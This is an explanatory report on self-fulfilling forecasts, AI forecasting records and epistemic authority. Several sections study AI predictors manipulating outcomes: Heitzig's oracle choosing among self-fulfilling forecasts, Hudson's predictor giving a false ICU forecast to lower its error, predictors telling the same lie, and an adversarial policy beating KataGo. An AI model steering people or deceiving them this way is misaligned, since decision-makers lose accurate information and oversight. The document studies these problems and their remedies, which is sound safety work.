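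Even with full access, an auditor can't tell whether the agency foresaw an outcome or controlled it. Suppose that in one trade half of the firms fail whatever the agency announces, while in another the share that fails is 0.1 + 0.8f, where f is the share the agency announces. If the agency announces 50% for both, half of the firms fail in both. The real files, the simulated outcomes and the agency's code are the same for the two trades. They differ only in how lenders would have reacted to a different forecast, which no file records. As Perdomo observes, someone looking at such data might conclude that the forecaster was simply very good and wasn't influencing anything.

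To find out whether a forecast is influencing the outcome, somebody has to change the forecast. The agency could announce a 30% risk for some firms chosen at random. If half of them still fail, it was predicting failures rather than causing them. If only 34% fail, its forecasts have been causing many of the failures. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2023) builds on this idea. Its method uses data from randomly assigned decisions to learn how outcomes respond to each decision. The same predictor can then serve people with different goals, including those who want accurate forecasts and those who want fewer failures. But the experiment requires permission to announce, for a while, numbers that the forecaster doesn't believe.

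### A prognosis that looks better as patients do worse

Doctors use forecasts to decide whom to treat. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying patients because of its side effects. The centre decides to treat only those expected to live longest. Its model, trained on records from when everyone received radiotherapy, predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, so the centre stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, which means the centre is withholding it from the patients it helps most.

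In an invented example, the centre sees equal numbers of patients with slow-growing and fast-growing tumours. When everyone received radiotherapy, 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% of those with fast-growing ones lived for six months. Under the new policy, survival stays at 60% for the slow-growing group but falls to 20% for the fast-growing group, so overall survival drops from 50% to 40%. Hospitals commonly judge such models by the chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, with ties counting as half. That figure rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because using the model has widened the gap in survival between the two groups.

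A calibration check would catch the problem at first, because the model would still be giving the second group a 40% chance. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after it starts guiding treatment, either no patient's treatment changed or the change made no difference. Their proof covers a simple setting, in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature and doctors had previously treated everyone or no one. But if the centre retrained its model on the new records, the model would predict 20% and would again be perfectly calibrated.

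The opposite mistake is also possible. Kim and Perdomo discuss American school districts that predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate and then give them extra help. When the help works, those pupils graduate and the forecasts look wrong. A district that judged the system by its accuracy might abandon it even though it was helping pupils. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend measuring the outcomes themselves, ideally by giving randomly chosen doctors access to the model and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients.

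A prediction can also keep doctors from learning whether a treatment would work, even when it doesn't change whether the patient dies. If doctors withdraw treatment because they expect a patient to die, and the patient would have died anyway, the prediction was correct, but the record can't show whether treatment would have failed. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* counts such cases as self-fulfilling because the prediction still affected how the patient died. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives an example in which a hospital denies ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. If ECMO later improved enough to save some of those patients, the hospital's records wouldn't show it.

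*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests that developers should give less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and look for patients doctors treated despite a poor forecast. Both steps help, but the first leaves less data to learn from, and the second works only while some doctors still ignore the forecast.

### The person who does the opposite

The agency could at least find one forecast that would come true, but with some audiences no such forecast exists. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* describes a machine that predicts people's next actions with 99% accuracy, provided that they haven't seen its predictions. The researchers then show its forecast to Bob, who is rebellious. He avoids an action if the machine gives it a probability of 50% or more and does it otherwise, so any number he sees will be on the wrong side of that threshold.

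Simon's pencil argument doesn't apply to Bob, because his behaviour jumps when the forecast reaches 50%. If he were only mildly contrary, and acted with probability 1 − f when the machine announced f, a forecast of 50% would be right.

Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, use two equations to explain why a predictor can fail when the person sees its prediction. The predictor must print 0 or 1, and its print-out P must match the person's later choice A, so P = A. If the person sees the print-out and always does the opposite, A = not-P. No value of P satisfies both equations, so knowing more about the person or using a faster computer doesn't help. The problem doesn't depend on free will, since a program that outputs 1 when given 0 and 0 when given 1 would cause it too.

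Rummens and Cuypers contrast a predictor embedded in the world with an imaginary one outside it. In a fully deterministic world, the outside predictor could work out that the embedded one will print 0 and that the person will then choose 1. The embedded predictor may calculate this too, but it can't print 1 without making that prediction false, because its print-out is a physical event that the person reacts to. An astronomer who predicts Jupiter's position is also embedded in the world, but her calculations have no noticeable effect on the planet.

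Bob's defiance makes him impossible to predict when he hears the prediction, but others can still control him. Anyone who knows his rule can get him to do something by announcing that he probably won't. The machine could even appear perfectly calibrated by choosing at random between announcing 50% and 49.99%. Bob would act about half the time, and a log rounded to whole percentages would record every forecast as 50%.

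Public institutions can behave like Bob for good reasons. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes a forecaster who has to announce the chance of a large Covid-19 outbreak. If the forecast is above 50%, the government imposes social distancing and there are few cases. If it is 50% or lower, the government does nothing and there are many cases. No forecast is right in this simplified world, although anyone who knows how the government behaves can tell exactly what each forecast would lead to.

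### What a predictor can do to stay accurate

A predictor whose audience reacts to its forecasts can stay accurate by withholding them from anyone who would act on them, as the machine did before Bob saw the screen. If people must hear the forecast, the predictor can announce one that will come true because they heard it. It can also steer events toward the outcome that is easiest to predict, through what it announces or through other actions.

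A question can have more than one self-fulfilling forecast. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks an AI system how likely her start-up is to succeed, knowing that her investors will read the answer. If the system announces 10%, they lose interest and the chance becomes 10%, while an answer of 90% brings in money and makes the chance 90%. An answer of 80% would also come true, though only precariously. Since all three are accurate, the system has to choose between them on some other basis, and its choice decides the company's prospects. Heitzig worries that a capable system could bend whatever selection rule it uses towards outcomes it favours.

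Researchers disagree about whether ordinary training would produce a system that exploits this freedom. *Predictors as Agents* originally argued that a powerful enough predictor, trained only for accuracy, would settle on whichever self-fulfilling forecast gave it the best score. The author has since withdrawn the argument. Suppose a system produces one self-fulfilling forecast 70% of the time and another 30%. Each comes true when the system produces it, so the two outcomes appear in the training data in the same proportions, and training to match the data does not shift the system towards whichever forecast scores better.

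*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) lists ways steering could still develop. A model may have learned to search for the forecast with the best expected score. Developers or markets may keep the models that score best and drop the others, regardless of how they achieved their scores. A model trained only on historical data, where it couldn't influence anything, may apply what it learned in a setting where it can. Withdrawing the argument therefore removes one reason to expect steering, but the others depend on how developers build and select their systems.

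### Removing the reward for steering

One proposal, called a "counterfactual oracle", is to erase some of a system's forecasts at random before anyone reads them, and to score the system only on those. Its best policy is then to predict what would happen if nobody read the forecast. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains that the system gains nothing by using its forecasts to influence the outcome, because what happens after people read a forecast doesn't affect its score.

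The drawback is that the forecasts describe a world in which nobody reads them. Suppose 20% of the firms would fail if the agency stayed silent. A counterfactual oracle announces 20%, lenders react, and 26% fail. As Heitzig says, the oracle's assumption that nobody will learn the answer is false as soon as somebody does. For warnings, this may be what people want. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that when people ask about future risks, they want predictions that will prove false because somebody acted on them. A health ministry can use a forecast of the epidemic it will get if it does nothing, but this kind of forecast doesn't help an investor who wants to know what will happen after everyone has read it.

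Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a range of probabilities chosen by a fixed mathematical rule. The range must be the smallest self-consistent set, meaning that if people adopt any part of the set and act on it, the resulting probability is still in the set. Under a mild assumption about how people react to ranges, the answer for the agency runs from 20%, the failure rate with no forecast, to 50%, the rate where repeated forecasting would end up. The rule leaves the oracle no choice of answer, but the oracle still has to estimate honestly how people would react to each possible answer, and the announcement still affects the firms.

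Another approach is to forecast what will happen under each action people might take. In the Covid example, the forecaster can say that there will be many cases without social distancing and few with it. Both statements are true whatever the government decides, so a correct forecast exists again. Boeken and colleagues show that this works when the forecast affects the outcome only through the action. If a gloomy forecast also kept people at home regardless of policy, the problem would return.

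Conditional forecasts also give the predictor a new way to steer outcomes, by influencing which action people choose. In Hudson's example, an intensive care unit treats a type of patient who has a 90% chance of dying with normal care and a 20% chance with extra care. The unit gives extra care only when the predicted risk is above 70%. With an ordinary forecast, the predictor gets its best score by predicting exactly 70%, which is as close to 90% as it can get without triggering extra care, so 90% of these patients die.

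Now suppose the unit asks for two forecasts, one for each kind of care, and chooses the care with the lower predicted risk. If both forecasts are accurate, the unit gives extra care, 20% of the patients die, and the average squared error is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If the predictor instead forecasts that 95% would die with extra care, the unit sticks to normal care, 90% of the patients die as forecast, and the error is only 0.09. The predictor scores better by giving the false forecast, and the unit never finds out because it never tries the extra care. Hudson builds on an earlier proof that the problem is general. With a single predictor, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike lets people always take the action they would prefer if they knew the truth.

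There are ways around this, but they have drawbacks. People could occasionally pick an action at random, so that every forecast has some chance of being tested, but a hospital can't commit to sometimes choosing a treatment it expects to kill the patient. People could instead reward the predictor according to how good the outcome is, but then they would have to write down what they value, which is one of the hard problems a pure predictor was supposed to avoid.

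Boeken and colleagues suggest changing what the score measures. If an event has a true probability of p and the forecast is f, the expected squared error is

(p − f)² + p(1 − p)

The first part is the forecaster's own mistake. The second is the unpredictability that would remain even with a perfect forecast, and steering the outcome improves the score by reducing this part. With enough repeated cases, scorers can estimate the second part and subtract it. The rating agency's errors for announcing 0%, 50% and 100% then become 0.01, 0 and 0.01, so it does best by announcing 50%. That forecast is honest, but half of the firms fail, instead of the tenth that would fail if the agency announced 0%.

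Hudson's solution is to make predictors compete. Each of two predictors is scored on its own accuracy minus the other's, so the scores always add up to zero. Making the outcome easier to predict helps both equally, so neither gains from it. Suppose that in the intensive care unit, a dishonest predictor forecasts that 95% of patients would die with extra care, an honest one forecasts 20%, and the unit uses the more favourable forecast for each option. It gives the extra care and 20% of the patients die. The dishonest predictor's average squared error is 0.72 and the honest one's is 0.16, so the dishonest predictor loses about 0.56 points and the honest one gains the same amount.

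Hudson proves that with two or more predictors, this kind of scoring and a suitable rule for choosing between actions lead to the best action in every equilibrium. An equilibrium is a situation in which no predictor could do better by changing its own forecasts while the others keep theirs. No other kind of symmetric scoring rule achieves this, so developers are unlikely to get the same incentives by accident.

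Hudson also tested the method on small neural networks in an artificial world with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes. The training deliberately rewarded networks for influencing the choice of action. Without competition, the networks became more accurate about the actions the decision maker chose but much less accurate about actions in general. The decision maker's results also stopped improving. With competition, accuracy and results both kept rising. Competition also removed manipulation that networks had already learned.

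These are toy experiments, and real choices are messier. Someone who asks only which restaurant she would enjoy most leaves the choice of dish open, and a forecast can still influence what she orders. Hudson shows that people can search even a very long list of actions with few comparisons, but they first have to describe the actions in enough detail.

The theorem also assumes that the predictors know the true probabilities and want only to score well. Two systems that shared a false belief about the extra care would give the same wrong forecast, and neither would outscore the other. The same would happen if both wanted the unit to withhold the care for some reason of their own and told the same lie.

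## How a track record is established and how far it reaches

People who can't follow a system's reasoning can still look at how often it has been right. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) considers the same problem with human specialists: what could justify a novice in trusting one apparent expert over another when they disagree about a subject she knows nothing about. He lists five kinds of evidence, which are the experts' arguments, the number of other experts who agree with each, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their past records.

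A novice usually can't check the technical steps of an argument, but she may notice that one of two experts answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman thinks this is some evidence of competence, though he warns that well-coached witnesses can also be quick and smooth. Chatbots are quick and smooth on nearly every topic, so this is weak evidence of their competence.

A second expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Suppose a system flags 90% of cancers and 10% of harmless shadows. A flag multiplies the odds of cancer by 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. If a second system is equally good and its errors are independent of the first's, a flag from both multiplies the odds by 81. But an exact copy of the first system will flag the same scans whether or not there is cancer, so a flag from both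 still multiplies the odds by only 9. Goldman compares such agreement to that of a guru's followers. He shows that even a follower who agrees with the guru only 80% of the time adds no evidence if that rate is the same whether the guru is right or wrong. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that this principle about dependent opinions isn't true in general, though it seems to hold for exact copies.

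Credentials mean less for machines than for people, because current AI's abilities are so uneven that a system could pass a radiology exam and still fail at something any radiologist can do.

Interests also matter when judging machines. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the reports funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. An AI system has no financial interests of its own, but its developer wants to sell it and often publishes its test results.

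Goldman thinks that experts' past records may be a novice's best evidence about which of them to trust. She can mark answers she could never have given, because many answers become easy to check later. In 2000 only a specialist could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day can check by looking up. Machines can supply this evidence better than people can. A juror cannot look up how often an expert witness has been right, whereas a hospital can test a copy of an AI system before relying on it.

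### How to score a forecaster

Forecasting is a good test of judgement because nobody can look up the answers in advance. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting experts' political and economic predictions and waiting to see which came true. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that the experts did barely better than random guessing. Tetlock later found a small group who did much better, and called them superforecasters.

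A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration alone doesn't show much skill. The forecasting website Metaculus reports in *FutureEval Spring Results* that 33% of the yes-or-no questions in its spring 2026 tournament for AI bots resolved as yes. A program that gave 33% to every question without reading any of them would have been perfectly calibrated.

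A useful score must therefore also reward forecasters for distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. It must allow for difficulty too, since anyone can be right about whether the sun will rise. Metaculus does both by comparing two teams on the same questions. If b is the probability that the bot team gave to what actually happened, and h is the probability that the human team gave to it, the bots' head-to-head score is

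100 × ln(b / h)

Suppose the bots give an event a 60% chance and the humans give it 75%. If it happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.60 / 0.75), or about −22. If it doesn't, the bots gave the actual outcome 40% and the humans gave it 25%, so the bots score about +47. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

The human team consists of ten "Pros", whom Metaculus picks for their records on the site. Metaculus picks the ten best bots by their scores on a separate set of questions, because using the comparison questions would favour bots that had been lucky on them. It also hides the Pros' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them.

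### From twenty points behind to a tie

Metaculus' *Can AI Outpredict Humans?* reported the first comparison, in which the Pros were clearly ahead on 113 questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the latest one.

| Period | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
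| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the real outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did. By summer 2026 the difference was about a quarter of one percent. Wilson gives a p-value of 0.935 for that result, which is the basis for the last interval in the table. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large 93.5% of the time. This doesn't prove that they are equal, since the interval includes a lead of about six points either way. Individually, four of the ten Pros still beat every bot.

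Small differences in skill take a very long time to detect. In spring, 99 shared questions fixed the gap to within about 3.6 points either way. That margin shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so reducing it to 1.25 points, the size of the gap itself, would take

99 × (3.62 / 1.25)² ≈ 830 questions

At roughly 300 questions a year, that many would take nearly three years to collect, and the bots would be obsolete by then. Confirming a gap as small as the one in summer would take more than 500 times as many questions as Metaculus used. When two forecasters are this close, we can't tell from their records which is better while the comparison is still useful.

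The Metaculus Cup, an open contest with about fifty questions a season, has produced more dramatic headlines. The best AI system came eighth in summer 2025 (NDTV, *AI Beats Humans In Predicting Future At International Competition*, 2025), and one came third in spring 2026. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) that AI systems took the top two places in September, the first time an AI had won.

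In July, forecasters on Metaculus had given a bot only a 15% chance of winning that Cup (Astral Codex Ten, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*). The result doesn't show that they were badly calibrated, because events given a 15% chance should happen about one time in seven. Luck also plays a large part in such a short contest. Only two people and two AI systems from the spring top ten were also in the top ten partway through the summer. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) compares the recent tournaments to exhibition matches, even though de Neufville works with Preseen, whose bots did well in them.

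### Copying the market's price

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, runs a larger test called ForecastBench. It turns the average squared error into an index:

100 × (1 − √average squared error)

A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who always answers 50% scores 50. Harford reports that superforecasters score 68.9, the best specialised AI systems 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8. A forecaster could score 68.9 by giving a probability of 68.9% to every event that then happened and 31.1% to every event that didn't. Harford notes that this is much better than guessing but much worse than omniscience.

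In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the top system, from a company called Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (p = 0.41). The system ranked above them on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites, which the institute considers a better test of judgement than questions generated from data series. But the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions. The institute adjusts for differences in difficulty and admits that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time.

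Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* raised the more serious objection that a system could do well on these questions by repeating what other people think. It noted that the forecasts of GPT-4.5, an earlier model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in the model's prompts. Good Judgment has an interest in the outcome because it sells human forecasts, but its objection can be checked.

In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated how well a program would score on market questions by copying the price it was given. The prompt for each question includes a price from ten days before the forecast is due, and repeating it would score about 70.9. The institute's own baseline models score 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50%. With the price, they score 68.1, so they would do better to repeat it unchanged. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than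 the price they were given.

No entry was demonstrably more accurate once Dominus allowed for having run 527 tests, some of which would favour an entry by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, scoring 76.6 and 75.6, and each passes when tested alone (p = 0.004 and 0.017). Dominus considers testing them alone fair because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who had always been the standard of comparison. It is less so for Cassi, which the institute had singled out because it was doing well on much the same data. Copying therefore explains a lot of the market scores further down the table, but probably not Cassi's. The superforecasters also saw the prices, so the objection about copying doesn't show that they are better than the machines.

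Dominus analysed more than 400,000 forecasts to find this out. Goldman's novice would have seen only a table with an AI system at the top, so even the kind of evidence best suited to novices can require an expert to interpret it.

### Is there a ceiling near the human level?

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, especially people working in teams with simple automated tools. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. Their reason, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, is that much of the error in these tasks comes from chance, and people's error rate is already close to the lowest possible.

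A forecaster's expected squared error combines the forecaster's own mistakes with the unpredictability that would remain even with a perfect forecast. Kapoor and Narayanan in effect claim that the best human forecasters' own mistakes are already small. A score measures only the total, so if people and machines tie, both may have reached the limit of what can be predicted, or the machines may be about to do better.

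The prediction about forecasting has held so far. The bots gained almost nineteen points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, but the one-point gain since then could easily be due to chance. Metaculus's Pros are trained and could discuss each question among themselves, so this contest is close to the one Kapoor and Narayanan had in mind, although it covers much more than geopolitics.

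The prediction may not hold for long. De Neufville reports that AI forecasters still can't read some web pages and are sometimes overconfident or misapply probability. If systems with these faults already tie with the best people, fixing the faults should put them ahead, unless nearly all of the remaining error is due to chance. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* suggests that the role of chance varies a lot by question. The result of a sports match may depend heavily on chance, while a good enough economist may be able to work out the economic effects of cheap AI labour.

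### What a clean record leaves open

A doctor may care less about a system's average accuracy than about how often it misses a cancer. Suppose it has read 300 scans that showed cancer and missed none. If it really missed 1% of cancers, the chance of such a clean record would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

A system that misses 1% of cancers has about a one in twenty chance of catching 300 in a row, so 300 cancers without a miss are just enough to set an upper limit of 1% on the miss rate at the usual 95% standard. A single miss in the 300 would raise that limit to about 1.6%. In general, the upper limit after n cases without a failure is about 3/n, because the chance of such a run, (1 − p)ⁿ, falls to 5% when the failure rate p is about 3/n. Showing that a system misses fewer than one cancer in ten thousand would therefore take about 30,000 cancers in a row without a miss.

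The rule assumes that the cases are independent and that future cases will resemble past ones. A software update or an opponent looking for a weakness can break the second assumption. By the early 2020s, the best programs for the board game Go were far stronger than any human player. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a program trained solely to beat one of them, KataGo. The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though amateurs could beat it. It won mainly by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring, a danger that KataGo didn't detect until too late. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 games out of 15 without a computer's help.

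KataGo's developers then trained it on positions of this kind. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested that defence and two others in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* and found that newly trained attackers could still beat each of them. Later programs may be harder to fool, but a long run of wins against ordinary opponents wouldn't show that they are.

KataGo's record was an accurate guide to how it would do against people trying to play good Go, but not to how it would do in the worst position somebody could construct. Average reliability is close to what the doctor needs, because tumours don't search for a scanner's blind spots. A bank that uses AI to detect fraud has to worry about the worst case, because criminals can keep trying until something works.

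### Questions unlike those in the record

Almost all of the questions in these forecasting records had clear answers within a few months. In July 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, asked FutureSearch, a commercial AI forecaster, how likely the US rate of respiratory infections was to halve by 2040. It gave 7%, Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. Their agreement is somewhat reassuring, but they may all be making the same mistake, and no such system has a record of forecasts made fourteen years in advance.

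How well AI systems forecast depends on the form of the question as well as its date. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. One such question is how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Answers to questions about causes are even harder to check, because real events can't be rerun. The institute is therefore testing AI forecasters on a computer strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

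Alexander also asked the two AI forecasters about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch gave it a 1% chance and Preseen 2.2%. Alexander's movement, which worries about the risks of AI, had recently put its money and energy into such a treaty. He rejected the forecasts because he thought the question was outside what AI forecasters are good at. He added that AI experts had sometimes beaten superforecasters at predicting AI, and he admitted that it was "a bad look" to reject the AI forecasts the first time they seriously conflicted with his views.

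His exception has some independent support. In November he wrote that leading human and AI forecasters had underestimated AI progress every year. One of his examples is a summer 2026 forecast that AI had only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics by the end of the year. One such error could be bad luck, but repeated errors in the same direction are evidence of poor calibration on this subject.

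However, those errors concern how fast AI improves, while a treaty also depends on what two governments will agree to. We can't tell whether 1% is too low just because forecasters underestimate AI progress, since faster progress might frighten the governments into a deal or leave them no time to negotiate one.

Alexander also applied the exception only after seeing the answer, so although the limit he points to is real, his use of it looks convenient. The question about infections was long-term and unusual too, yet he was pleased when a second AI system and a human gave similar numbers for it. The two treaty forecasts were also close to each other. The exception would be much more convincing if he had said beforehand that he would ignore any AI forecast about such a treaty, including an encouraging one.

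Even if he was right to set the forecasts aside, doing so gives him no reason to think the treaty likely. He could have accepted them and still supported the treaty, because a small chance of a treaty can be worth paying for if enough depends on it. A donor most needs to know how much her money would raise that chance, and AI forecasters have hardly any record on such questions of cause and effect.

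## Whether a better record should replace your own reasons

Alexander set aside the treaty forecasts because he trusted his own reasons more on that subject. Defenders of preemption think that once you recognise a source as the better judge of a question, you should stop weighing your reasons against its verdict. Their opponents hold the total evidence view, that you should weigh the verdict as one strong reason alongside your others.

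Preemption began as a theory about orders. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that someone has legitimate authority over you if following her orders would help you act on the reasons that already apply to you better than judging for yourself would. Suppose a fire chief orders everyone out of a building, and one firefighter thinks the floor will hold. If he obeys only when his own opinion of the floor doesn't outweigh the order, he loses much of the benefit of having a chief who knows more about floors, so the order should replace his reasons.

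The philosopher Linda Zagzebski extended this theory to belief in 2012. As Jäger sets out her account, you should treat someone as an authority when you conscientiously judge that you are more likely to get the truth by believing what they believe than by working it out yourself. The authority's belief then replaces your own reasons for and against. Zagzebski (2017), in *Trust in Others and Self-Trust*, adds that the replaced reasons still support beliefs outside the authority's domain. A doctor who accepts a system's verdict on a scan can still use what she knows about lungs when deciding how to treat a cough.

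### The track-record argument

The main argument for preemption, which Zagzebski took over from Raz, goes like this:

1. The authority is right more often than you are on questions of this kind.
2. If you adopt its answer every time, you will be right as often as it is.
3. If you sometimes keep your own answer when the two of you disagree, you will be right less often than it is.
4. So you will be right most often if you always adopt its answer.
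5. So its answer should replace your own reasons.

Suppose a machine is right 95% of the time on yes-or-no questions, you are right 70% of the time, and your errors are independent of the machine's. In 1,000 questions, the results will on average be:

| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| You right | 665 | 35 |
| You wrong | 285 | 15 |

You and the machine disagree on 320 questions, and the machine is right on 285 of them, or 89%. If you adopt its answer every time, you get 950 questions right. If you keep your own answer in a random half of the disagreements, you get 825.

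Step 3 assumes that you can't tell which disagreements are the 35 that you would win. Raz made this assumption openly, by supposing that no other relevant information was available. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey thinks there are exceptions because, as Grundmann explains in *Preemptive Authority*, she holds that a layperson's highly confident judgement can sometimes outweigh an expert's. In the example, you are wrong in about eight times as many disagreements as you are right (285 / 35 ≈ 8.1). Overruling the machine whenever you feel certain would therefore improve your accuracy only if your rate of feeling certain were more than eight times as high when you were right as when you were wrong. If the two rates were equal, you would lose about eight correct answers for every one you gained.

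### When your view changes the decision

The first four steps are sound if that assumption holds, but the fifth doesn't follow from them. Although your view never changes which answer you should accept, it does change how sure you should be. You and the machine agree on 680 questions, and the shared answer is right on 665 of them, or 98%. If you know only the machine's answer, you should be 95% confident in it. If you also know your own, your confidence should rise to 98% when the two agree and fall to 89% when they don't.

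An order allows no room for this difference, because the firefighter either leaves the building or stays. Belief comes in degrees, which is one reason to doubt that Raz's argument carries over to belief. Wright's *Epistemic Authority, Epistemic Preemption, and the Intellectual Virtues* (2016) also concludes that it doesn't.

The difference in confidence matters when it would change what you do. Suppose half of the shadows the doctor sees on lung scans are cancer, and that she is right 70% of the time and the system 95%, whether a shadow is cancerous or harmless. If missing a cancer is 12 times as bad as doing a needless biopsy, a biopsy is worth doing when the chance of cancer is above 1/13, or about 7.7%.

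Take 100 shadows that the system classifies as harmless. Five of them are cancer. If the doctor ignores her own readings, she sees a 5% risk every time and sends everyone home, at a cost of 5 × 12 = 60. But she would have agreed with the system about 68 of these shadows, where the risk is 2.2%, and disagreed about 32, where it is 10.9%. If she orders biopsies for the 32, she misses 1.5 cancers on average and does 28.5 needless biopsies, at a cost of

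1.5 × 12 + 28.5 = 46.5

So she does better by using her own reading, even though the system's answer is more likely to be right in each of these cases. This holds when a missed cancer is between about 8 and 44 times as bad as a needless biopsy. Below that range she should send all 100 patients home whatever she thinks of their scans, and above it she should order a biopsy for all of them.

In this report's opening case, the system's answer was cancer and the doctor saw a harmless shadow. With these figures, the chance of cancer is 89%. She should order the biopsy and believe that the patient probably has cancer, but she should be less sure of it than if she had also thought the shadow was cancer.

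### Whether the source has already used your evidence

Grundmann defends preemption without relying on the track-record argument. Suppose a man sees some widgets that look red, and a trustworthy colleague tells him that a red light is shining on them. He now has an undercutting defeater, which is a reason to stop treating something as evidence but not a reason to believe the opposite. The widgets may still be red, but their looking red is no longer evidence that they are, however vivid the colour.

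Grundmann argues that an expert's verdict does the same to a layperson's reasons. A pupil learns that, according to Einstein, there may be no absolute fact about whether two events are simultaneous. Her everyday experience suggests otherwise, but Einstein had everyday experience too and was much better at working out what it showed. If she weighs her experience against his verdict, her opinion will differ slightly from the one she recognises as the best available response to the evidence. She may also be counting the same evidence twice.

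Grundmann restricts the claim to cases where the layperson has no reason to think that she has relevant evidence the expert lacks, that the expert is relying on reasons from outside the field, or that the evidence permits more than one rational answer. He thinks most encounters between laypeople and experts meet these conditions.

The example of the machine that is right 95% of the time doesn't meet the first condition. Under a red light, white widgets look as red as red ones, so the man can't learn their colour by looking. But if your errors are independent of the machine's, your opinion remains informative after you have heard its answer. Now suppose the hospital feeds the doctor's notes into the system before it produces its answer. Its 95% may then already reflect her opinion, and if she raises it to 98% because she agrees, she counts that opinion twice. A system that was given her reading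 and used it properly could give a 10.9% chance of cancer where she had seen cancer and 2.2% where she hadn't, and she could adopt those numbers unchanged.

Whether preemption is right in a given case depends largely on whether your reasons still carry information once you know the machine's verdict. Experiments are needed to find out how often people's errors are independent of a machine's.

Critics of preemption have tried to show that your own reasons count even when the authority shares them. Jäger suggests that if you and an authority believe something for the same reason, you can add to that reason the fact that the authority found it good. This may justify more confidence than you had before, but not more than the authority has. If the system relied on a shadow's ragged edge to estimate a 95% chance of cancer, learning that it did so doesn't make cancer more likely than 95%.

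Grundmann and his co-author Jan Constantin also discuss cases where a layperson has a method as good as the expert's. An astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible on a certain evening, and a layperson looks up at a clear sky and sees nothing. They say the layperson can trust her eyes because the question no longer belongs to the astronomer's special domain. Jäger finds it odd that, on this view, the astronomer would lose her authority even if the layperson looked up and saw the comet. But this seems harmless, because nobody needs an astronomer's word that a comet is there once they can see it, and the astronomer remains the authority on when it will return.

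### What people may lose by preempting

Even where preemption gives the most accurate beliefs, people may want other things from an authority. In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), Jäger calls Zagzebski's approach "Hobbesian" and proposes a "Socratic" one. Good teachers usually want pupils to see which of their reasons were good, which were bad and how they fit together, rather than abandon those reasons and repeat the teacher's conclusion. Socrates often claimed not to know the answer, but he still helped people understand the question.

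A preemptionist can reply that you can still study your own reasons even if you no longer base your belief on them. A chess student can accept a program's verdict that her move loses and then spend an hour finding out why. This answers much of the objection for people who have time to do this. But a student who only asks for verdicts will gain accurate beliefs about positions and little understanding of chess.

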